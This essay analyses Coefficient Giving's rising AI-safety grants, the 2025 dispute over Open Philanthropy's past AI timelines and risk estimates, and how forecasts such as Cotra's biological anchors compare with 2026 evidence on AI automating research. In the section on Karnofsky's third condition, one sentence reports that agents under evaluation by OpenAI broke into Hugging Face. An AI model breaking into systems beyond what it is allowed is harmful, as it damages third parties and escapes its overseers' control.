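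A belief in shorter timelines would explain some of this. Money spent after transformative AI arrives may be too late to reduce the risk, so a funder who now expects it earlier should spend sooner. Oehlsen named shorter timelines first among her reasons for urgency. But she also wrote that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines", so much of the spending could make sense to someone who expected transformative AI in 2050.

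Her second reason was that Coefficient Giving expected a wave of new donors, though it was unclear how much they would give or when. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and Oehlsen wanted them to be large enough to use the new funds well. Berger thought the AI boom would probably produce much of this new philanthropy, and he wrote that Good Ventures, the main funder, was also eager to give faster. The growth of AI companies could therefore raise spending both by convincing staff that the technology is close and by creating wealthy donors, and the spending totals don't show how much of the increase comes from each.

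Better grant opportunities also contributed. Grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That rise accounts for about three-fifths of the year's increase in AI funding, if both sets of figures count grants the same way. Berger said grants rose because more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical, so a lack of funding and talent now limited progress more than a lack of promising research ideas. Staff invited proposals and made more than 200 grants.

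Even so, in March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would rather create organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By September, Oehlsen expected it to almost triple. Between those statements, staff had shortened their investigations and removed steps from the approval process. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to establish an institute. Faster procedures would have increased giving even if nobody had changed their forecast.

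Some of the rise may also reflect longer grants. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If each grant is counted in full in the year it was approved, the two add about $138 million to one year's total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. The three-year grant also suggests that Coefficient Giving was not sure transformative AI would arrive within two years.

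Spending grew in other areas as well. By September 2026, the year's biosecurity total was already five times the 2024 figure, and Oehlsen wrote that giving to global health and farm animal welfare was also rising significantly. The largest grant Coefficient Giving had ever announced was $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for malaria nets, in partnership with GiveWell. AI's share of giving did grow in 2025, when AI commitments more than doubled while total giving rose by just over half.

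In its newsletters since Oehlsen's post, Coefficient Giving has kept advertising Project Tailwind, a search for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, but has given no newer date for transformative AI.

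## December 2025: the dispute over whether the old views were wrong and directed the money

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky asked people who had worked at or near Open Philanthropy to show that he was wrong about its past. People kept asking him in private for his view of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about giving harsh answers that nobody had been able to dispute. Before writing a longer critique, he wanted to check the belief at its centre. It had four parts:

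- Before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy in effect put the median date for AGI 30 years away or more, and the chance of "utter ruin" from AI at 10% or less.
- It had reasoned badly to get there.
- These beliefs controlled its funding.
- It publicly promoted them at the expense of better ones.

He extended the charge to effective altruism generally, especially its Oxford branch. His examples were Cotra's 2020 report and Carlsmith's 5%, which he called a blatant case of the multiple-stage fallacy. He remembered that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected later dates. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those premises. This is his most direct evidence that the views controlled funding, but it rests on his memory, and he didn't name the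 staff or say when they told him.

### The evidence he would accept

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter AI timelines or higher risk estimates had directed substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He ruled out internal debate, invitations to speak and forum posts by mid-level employees as signs of mere tolerance.

He also ruled out public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which he thought had done harm. He compared them to an announcement on a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a few passengers are starting to listen, when a person in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship takes on enough water to sink as early as next week.

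That announcement might calm people who were about to leave the ship enough to keep them aboard, but it would alarm people who had thought the ship was sound. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like a big bet on AI arriving early, compared with what most people implicitly thought.

Yudkowsky was right that a 10% chance by 2036 doesn't contradict a median of 30 years. But a funder can choose to act on the 10%, so that estimate may be good evidence about where the money went. He excluded some of the most relevant writing from the period by ruling it out altogether.

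When a reader asked about the cutoff, Yudkowsky said that ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on opinions that the people it cared about would find acceptable. If so, a shorter timeline announced in 2023 might show only that different opinions had become acceptable, so the cutoff is a fair one for testing his theory. Davidson's model was working by December 2021, but Open Philanthropy had not yet published it, so on these terms it would count only if it had already affected grants.

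### What Open Philanthropy believed

The best support for Yudkowsky's summary came from a safety researcher who disagreed with most of his other claims. The researcher had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley AI research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and told Yudkowsky that he had some knowledge beyond the public record. He said that if he had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy as of about 2020, he would choose a median of around 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He thought this left out "tons of detail" but was a reasonable simplification.

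The documents support him on dates. Karnofsky's 2021 posts gave a median of about 2060, almost forty years away, and he now says they also broadly describe his thinking for several years before that. This also fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who differed from Cotra expected later dates.

The staff and advisers around Karnofsky may have expected AI sooner. In his reply to Yudkowsky, William MacAskill said his impression was that people in and around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. He said his own views on timelines at the time had been wrong, but that they shouldn't be taken as representative of Oxford. The medians Toby Ord collected there in 2017 support this last point. Neither man claimed that the people with shorter timelines were setting Open Philanthropy's budget.

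Matthew Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had changed the event being forecast. Cotra's 2050 was her median date for AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast, a standard she called very extreme, and someone who expects that by 2050 might expect AGI earlier. Another commenter guessed that Cotra's date for an AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy alone would be around 2056. "30 years" is therefore a fair label for the published forecasts, but nobody can convert it into a precise date for the event Yudkowsky fears.

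His claim about risk is weaker. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Karnofsky gave 10% to 90% as the range of reasonable estimates for the chance of AI takeover. His reply to Yudkowsky implies that he had held a similar view for most of the period in dispute. Karnofsky was in charge of the work on AI risk, so his view was not that of a tolerated dissenter.

In a 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy staff also estimated the chance that AI systems would drastically reduce the value of the future by failing to do what their deployers intended. They gave 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four people may not be representative, but they answered before the dispute began. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* in 2025 that his inside view had been far more pessimistic since 2010 than Carlsmith's 5%. A commenter whom others call Buck told Yudkowsky that he had found Carlsmith's low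 estimate silly at the time, and that most people making AI-risk grants had thought the risk was higher.

Yudkowsky did not accept Karnofsky's range as a counterexample. He wrote that it was no help on a sinking ship, especially if "takeover" could include good outcomes. Another commenter thought that Karnofsky had clearly meant a catastrophe and that the low end of his range was useful to state publicly. Yudkowsky's reply was about whether the statement helped, but his original claim was about what Open Philanthropy believed. The written evidence is against that claim, although Karnofsky's range appears to assume that transformative AI arrives, while Carlsmith's 5% does not.

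### Whether the reasoning was bad

The commenter titotal told Yudkowsky that it was too early to call the probabilities bad, because neither AGI nor an AI catastrophe had happened. That is a good reason to be careful about judging the numbers, but it doesn't answer an objection to how someone reached them, since a bad method can still produce a correct estimate.

Owen Cotton-Barratt found a surprising amount of "normative judgment" in something presented as a fact check. He had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest. He thought they had failed at the hard problem of forming beliefs about timelines that didn't depend on what pleased their funders and friends. In his view, they had never realised how hard it was. He called the results "facially absurd" and ultimately self-serving.

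Yudkowsky's criticism of biological anchors led to a more specific exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has long argued for short timelines and regards his own work as building on Cotra's. Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition and then choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure, and he accepted that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

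If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, people could use Cotra's framework without accepting a late date. It would then be a weaker forecasting tool than readers might expect from its length. It would also poorly explain why Open Philanthropy's leaders favored a date of 2050 or 2060, because they could have chosen other inputs.

### Where the money went

Buck, who gave the fullest answer on funding, told Yudkowsky that many staff had thought AI work would do more good if AI arrived early and was hard to align, so they aimed their grants at that scenario. He thought this was true of most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding, and that staff would have made very different grants if they had simply assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

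A funder can aim at a scenario it considers unlikely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036. One grant would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but only if transformative AI arrives by then. Another would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points, but only if transformative AI arrives later.

- Early grant: 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 points
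- Late grant: 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085 points

The early grant is worth almost twice as much, even though the funder thinks it will probably turn out to be useless.

Documents from the time support part of this. Buck cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which tied AI's priority to the twenty-year forecast. The page for the 2017 OpenAI grant is better evidence because it ties a specific sum, $30 million, to the possibility of early arrival. The two documents show that this possibility influenced substantial funding well before ChatGPT, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked for.

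They don't establish Buck's claim about most of the money. To establish it, someone would need to know the reasoning behind each grant. Buck admitted that he wasn't sure how to make the claim precise and that he had presented no evidence for the half about risk.

The argument also applies better to the choice between AI projects than to the size of the AI budget. Cotra had described a probability threshold for moving money to AI from other causes, so a higher estimate might have meant a larger total. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said more broadly that the team was making very large decisions about money and talent based on its hypothesis about the century. Beliefs did direct funding, but a belief about this century is much looser than a 30-year median, and someone who expected AI in 2035 could also have acted on that looser belief.

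The former CHAI researcher agreed with Buck about grants for technical research, and thought a shorter timeline or higher risk estimate would have changed them little. He did not know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund people to spread a more urgent message, though he recalled few such projects being ready for money in 2020. The early views could have had more effect on that kind of funding, because a funder who thinks there are probably thirty years left can easily justify technical research but has less reason to pay for urgent public warnings.

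Yudkowsky's own example was MIRI, where the evidence points to concern about reputation. One commenter had heard that academics told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI's people were cranks, and that the staff worried about their own credibility. According to the same commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its write-up of an early MIRI grant that anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million would have been reasonable, and that it chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send. The story about the academics is a rumour, but anyone can check the grant write-up. If the commenter describes it correctly, concern about appearances cost MIRI up to $1 million. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that Open Philanthropy cared too much about looking respectable, but it does not show that a 30-year median was the reason for the smaller grant.

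### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky conceded that the dates he forecast in 2021 might have been bad forecasts, depending on how foreseeable the later change was, but he disagreed that this implied bad grantmaking. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that he could easily think of people who had predicted something poorly but made good decisions, and of others who had done the reverse.

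Forecasting takes a lot of work, so he often looks for the least he needs to make a good decision. He compared this to stock trading, where a trader needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk, but puts much less work into a full probability distribution for its future price. Plans differ in how much they depend on one prediction being right, and some do reasonably well in many possible futures.

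He said it had been very important to him that Open Philanthropy take the best opportunities available if time was short. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time considering what it should do with ten, five or three years left. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. As he remembers it, some wanted grantmakers to give as much money as possible to almost anything that could plausibly absorb it. He still wouldn't want more of that attitude, even if AGI were a year away.

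The distinction is sound, and it explains why an estimate of at least 10% was enough for some purposes. But his 2016 forecast affected how highly he ranked AI, so predictions and decisions were not fully separate. His defence works best for choices that would have been the same at 15% and at 50%. Cotra's 2022 update is one example, since by her account the earlier date did not change spending. Hiring may be a counterexample, because a leader who thought arrival by 2031 more likely than not might have built a larger team years earlier.

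Karnofsky invited critics to say which decisions had been bad and why. That is a better question than whether his median was right, but critics can't answer it without knowing what the planning for ten, five and three years led to, and he named no grant that came out of it. His account depends on his memory, though plans or meeting notes from those years could confirm it if someone published them.

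### Publishing and promoting

The former CHAI researcher denied that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote a 30-year median. He told Yudkowsky that it published reports to improve the discussion, and that the reports disagreed with each other: Davidson's 2021 priors gave much later dates than Cotra's report, and Davidson's 2023 model gave earlier ones. He had once been frustrated when someone at Open Philanthropy declined to give him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it was somewhat confounding for the reports to come from a big funder, but thought it mattered more that anyone had published reasoning in such detail.

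Cotra's request that people not circulate her graphics fits this account better than Karnofsky's blog does. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he presented his estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and the staff reports behind it, to general readers. He invited criticism of the case but also tried to persuade people of it. He most wanted them to accept that transformative AI could well come this century, which in 2021 would have moved most readers towards earlier dates. Buck similarly said that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for AI in less than 30 years. He acknowledged that this did not contradict Yudkowsky's claim about the median.

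Yudkowsky blamed the organisation more than he blamed Cotra, because it had sponsored and cited her work. He said he would probably not have objected if it had labelled the report obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

He also argued that money from a relaxed funder does harm even when it goes to worried researchers. If a grantmaker says that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for papers just in case, he expects the papers to make things worse, because researchers who share the funder's outlook are more likely to get grants and the others learn what they can safely say. Buck called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. At least one staff member tried to prevent this kind of influence by refusing to share views with CHAI, though grantees could still have guessed Open Philanthropy's views from its reports.

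Yudkowsky said, for example, that a funder could hire superforecasters and be told there was a 1% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter replied that superforecasters had been much more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff, so forecasters trying to please the funder would have given higher numbers. The commenter also questioned the 1%, because the report on the 2022 forecasting tournament implied at least 5%. Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters might have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted reassuring disagreement. He saw the same wish behind the 2023 contest, for which Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records $225,000 in prizes. But in the same comment he said he should move somewhat towards thinking the superforecasters had been honest and bad at forecasting AI. The commenter answered that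 it was just as plausible that Open Philanthropy would want more extreme forecasters, to make itself look moderate.

Yudkowsky conceded less about the ship comparison. When Buck pointed out that Open Philanthropy had prepared for early arrival, Yudkowsky replied that the person in the suit might also say that of course the passengers must prepare for a faster sinking. Whether that excuses the man in the suit depends on what would have happened if he had never stood up. Buck thought the comparison failed because this person was also one of the main people preparing. Yudkowsky doubted that the preparation had helped. He thought that only ChatGPT made people take the danger seriously, and that Open Philanthropy's influence was strongly harmful after that. Grant records show what Open Philanthropy funded, but we can't tell from them who would have listened to MIRI without that funding.

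## How the early expectations stand in late 2026

The dates in Open Philanthropy's early forecasts have not yet passed. This table lists the main forecasts, along with later ones by the same people and the 2017 estimates from Oxford.

| Author | Date | Event forecast | Probability by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | May 2016 | Transformative AI, by his three conditions | At least 10% | None given |
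| Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | AGI | Over 50% for six of the eight | 2034 (middle of the eight) |
| Cotra | September 2020 | AI able to make the economy grow ten times as fast | About 15% | About 2050 |
| Davidson, from priors | March 2021 | AGI | 8% | After 2100, if ever |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | Over 10% | About 2060 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% | 2040 |
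| Davidson's model | 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | Under 50% | 2043 |
| Cotra | Early 2025 | A milestone weaker than transformative AI | Over 50% (implied) | 2031–32 |
| Karnofsky | December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% | About 2031 |

As of December 2026, a little more than half of the twenty years in Karnofsky's original forecast have passed. The forecast remains open until May 2036, but we can already ask how close AI has come to meeting his conditions and whether the reasoning behind the forecasts was sound.

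### How close AI is to the conditions of 2016

AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of Karnofsky's three conditions. By late 2026, it had not clearly met any of them.

The condition about science requires AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing another transformative technology. Because no system in 2016 could do such work unaided, Karnofsky stressed that these systems could. The best-measured case today is research on AI itself, which is a favourable case because the experiments run on computers and give results quickly. An AI that could do all of this research might still be unable to develop a new drug or energy source.

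In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which includes figures on its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. OpenAI estimated that these agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

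A research project contains many tasks of this length. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would complete five in a row, with no second attempts, about 2% of the time. That figure understates how useful agents are, because they can try again and people step in when they fail, but it illustrates how far they are from doing a whole project alone. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may reflect researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

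People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and safety monitoring still credited only people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

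In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, and people supervised the work.

The most independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on a benchmark index before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause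 it. People remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated, but if they were right, something other than labour must be holding research back, because progress had only about doubled. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had expected such a bottleneck, arguing that faster researchers gain little if they spend their time waiting for computers.

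OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This is much closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold gain, though the companies and questions differ.

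Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If AI can't do that in its most favourable field, it falls short of Karnofsky's condition.

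The condition about jobs requires AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of its wages. The Remote Labor Index, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests a related ability. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Progress has been rapid, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

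In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Both tests cover only work done at a computer. Much of the world's workforce farms, builds, cooks, sells or cares for people, so AI without capable robots is unlikely to meet the part of the condition about job numbers. It might meet the part about wages sooner, since office jobs in rich countries pay far more than most manual work elsewhere.

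Neither part requires AI to have replaced anyone, so employment, wage and economic growth figures are all weak evidence. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's post in December 2025, put growth in the world economy at 2–3% a year. That ordinary rate means that no transition like the industrial revolution has reached the economy as a whole, but it doesn't rule out the existence of a sufficiently capable system.

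Karnofsky's remaining condition is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition. Among these technologies, hacking by AI agents attracted the most attention in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A weapon can be dangerous and change how countries fight without changing civilisation as much as factories and steam power did. There is no sign yet of a change that large, although people may recognise what drove it only years later.

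### Whether a few broad methods were enough

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast depended on the hypothesis that deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs, might be enough to produce transformative AI. That hypothesis could be right or wrong whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036.

Evidence from the past ten years favours this over the view that each intellectual function needs its own method. The Remote Labor Index tests the same few models on work as different as audio editing and computer-aided design. General-purpose language models write programs, translate, summarise papers and help run experiments, and most of these abilities come from one kind of neural network trained in broadly the same way.

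In 2016, Karnofsky gave unsupervised learning as an example of a problem that could be hard enough to slow the field dramatically. Unsupervised learning instead became one of the main sources of progress. Language models gain most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in enormous amounts of unlabelled writing.

Astral Codex Ten looked back on biological anchors in early 2026 and found no change of paradigm since Cotra's report. The one notable break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computation while working on an answer. Both this change and the transformer, the network design Google researchers published in 2017, could be counted either as breakthroughs or as extensions of deep learning. Karnofsky's hypothesis allowed for either, which made it easier to satisfy.

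It is still unclear whether these methods are enough for transformative AI. OpenAI's researchers complained to the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to check closely. More training of the same kind may fix this, or the fix may require a method that nobody has found.

Karnofsky deserves credit for being right about the methods. That doesn't show that his 10% estimate was right, because someone could have been just as right about the methods and expected transformative AI in 2060.

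### The inputs to biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 model is easier to test because she gave numbers for spending, hardware and algorithms. Superforecasters answered some of the same questions in a 2022 tournament.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, early 2025 |
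| Yearly growth in computation per dollar | 32% | 18% | 35–60% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 30% | – | About 200% |
| Effective compute after one year, as a multiple | 3.6 | – | 10.7 |

Cotra's spending forecast was much closer than the superforecasters'. Her figure is two and a half times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, while theirs is less than a tenth of that cost. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, so GPT-4.5 had passed their 2050 forecast by early 2025.

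Spending has kept growing since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that pays for the largest training run. GPT-4.5 cost about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. If Anthropic spent the same share of its current annual rate on one run, that run would cost a little over $2 billion, compared with the roughly $1.4 billion that Cotra's assumptions give for 2026.

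Cotra was also slightly pessimistic about hardware. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, but it has been halving about every 1.5 to 2.3 years.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's model against Epoch's data, a comparison that appeared in Astral Codex Ten. Effective compute had grown about three times as fast each year as Cotra and Davidson had assumed, and algorithms accounted for most of the gap. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with about 2.8-fold in their forecasts, partly because companies trained their models for longer, which neither forecaster had included.

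The difference compounds quickly. Over five years, multiplying by 3.6 gives about 600, and multiplying by 10.7 gives about 140,000.

By a rough calculation, the faster growth in effective compute brings the date forward by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The median for Cotra's medium-task anchor was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 300 billion times as much. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year from 2020, it reaches that level in about 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold, it gets there in about 2031. Cotra's own model gives a date later than 2041 because it assumes that spending grows more slowly after 2025. The 2031 date requires today's exceptional growth to last into the next decade.

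The main study Cotra relied on measured how little computing power researchers needed to match an older image-recognition program. The result works out to an improvement of about 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had not deliberately assumed slower progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Image recognition was an easy task by then, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

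Her choice of anchors mattered less than the 2021 debate suggested. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates, because the very low and very high anchors roughly cancel out. Disagreements about how much compute is required also matter less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold disagreement shifts the date by a little over five years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

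The same review treats the short-task anchor as ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is now working through those that take hours. This seems to confuse the length of task a finished model can handle with Cotra's horizon, which was how long a developer must wait for feedback during training. Models trained mainly to predict the next word can now do programming tasks that take people several hours, which is arguably evidence that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than she expected.

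Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also criticised Cotra's model as overconfident, because it used wide distributions for how much computation training would require but single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. If she had allowed for a reasonable chance that algorithms would improve much faster, more of her probability would have fallen in the 2020s and 2030s, even with the same central estimate.

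### AI's contribution to its own development

Cotra's 2020 model also left out AI that speeds up AI research. When Astral Codex Ten reviewed the model in early 2026, this effect had "barely begun". METR's November assessment suggests it had become substantial at Anthropic by October, which could make AI progress over the next few years faster than past trends imply.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the following 12 months, but it had low confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times as Anthropic gave it more details. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts AI capable of improving itself without human help less than a year away. One doubling at one company, with a wide confidence interval, is very little to extrapolate from. The same finding better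 supports Davidson's more modest claim that AI speeds up research before it can do all of it.

Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model and got full automation around 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this result to correcting the growth rates, and takes it as a sign that the underlying approach was sound. But correcting the growth rates alone moved the model's date only from about 2040 to late 2034.

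The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. This implied that full automation would take almost 10,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had thought. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. The 2030 date therefore depends on this judgement as well as on measured trends that Cotra could have forecast better.

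### Scoring a forecast before the deadline

Karnofsky's early and recent forecasts for 2036 look far apart, and a simple calculation shows how far. Suppose that in 2016 he gave transformative AI exactly a 10% chance and spread it evenly over the twenty years. Five percentage points would then belong to the first decade. Once that decade has passed without transformative AI, those points are gone, and the chance for the second decade is

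0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

He now gives more than 50%, which raises the odds from about 1:18 to better than 1:1. Justifying that change would require the past decade's evidence to be at least eighteen times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

That overstates how much he must have changed his mind, because 10% was a lower bound. If his best estimate in 2016 was really 30%, the same calculation gives about 18% for the second decade, and evidence a little under five times as likely would be enough. He may also have thought the second decade more likely than the first. A forecaster who put 2% on the first decade and 8% on the second would still have about 8% after the first had passed.

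A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, but its score under each possible outcome can be calculated in advance. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave that outcome twice the probability another did scores one bit more. In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI by 2036 a 15% chance. A forecaster who gave it 40% would score about 1.4 bits more than Cotra if it arrives by then, and about 0.5 bits less if it doesn't.

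- If it arrives by 2036, the 40% forecast wins by log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.4 bits.
- If it doesn't, the 15% forecast wins by log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.5 bits.

Anyone who now puts the chance above about 26% should expect the 40% forecast to score better. Even if it does, its lead of 1.4 bits will be modest, since correctly predicting a coin toss with certainty scores one bit better than saying 50%. A friend of Cotra's made much the same point in her defence, and doubted that many groups were giving much higher probabilities for this period when she wrote her report.

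A full comparison would also include the years that have already passed. One of the eight people Toby Ord asked in 2017 had a median of 2024. When that year ended without AGI, that person's forecast scored about one bit worse than one that gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving by then.

### Other people's forecasts

Ord wrote under Yudkowsky's post that he thinks the Oxford group's estimates have held up well. Their middle date of 2034 is closer than Cotra's 2050 to what many forecasters now say, but those forecasters could be wrong, since the dates are still in the future.

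Some much simpler forecasts gave even earlier dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s based on the number of operations the brain performs each second. If AGI arrives then, their forecasts will have been more accurate than Cotra's, though they took less work and were made twenty years earlier. But Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Because the method has given such different dates, one accurate forecast would be only weak evidence that it works.

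The 2022 superforecasters can be scored on one capability that AI has since achieved, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their answers implied about a 5% chance that AI would reach that level by 2025. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely, giving it about 8% and 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so on a logarithmic score Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit and the superforecasters by about 1.7 bits.

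Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra is harder to score because he didn't publish a distribution. He said her dates were too late, which now looks right. He also expected people to find a new paradigm before the existing one could produce AGI in the 2050s, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the existing paradigm made progress sooner. His own dates may prove too early. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

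### Whether the medians were too late

Astral Codex Ten says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra and Karnofsky have both abandoned their old medians. The 2020 model also put the chance of arrival by about 2030, now a common central estimate, at less than 10%.

Barnett disagrees about Cotra's report. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, he wrote that nothing had falsified the report's dates. He still considered about 2050 a reasonable median for the event Cotra had defined, and his own median was about 2045. That event requires economic growth of 20–30% a year, and Barnett noted that most economists think even 6% is implausible this century.

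Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are forecasting different events. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to automate most AI research by 2031 and the economy to grow ten times faster only in the 2040s, because faster growth also requires factories, robots and power stations, which take time to build.

Slow adoption can't justify the later date, though, because Cotra assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable. The later date requires either that AI stay too limited until the 2040s or that physical constraints hold growth down even when people use AI fully. Barnett didn't say in the comment which he had in mind.

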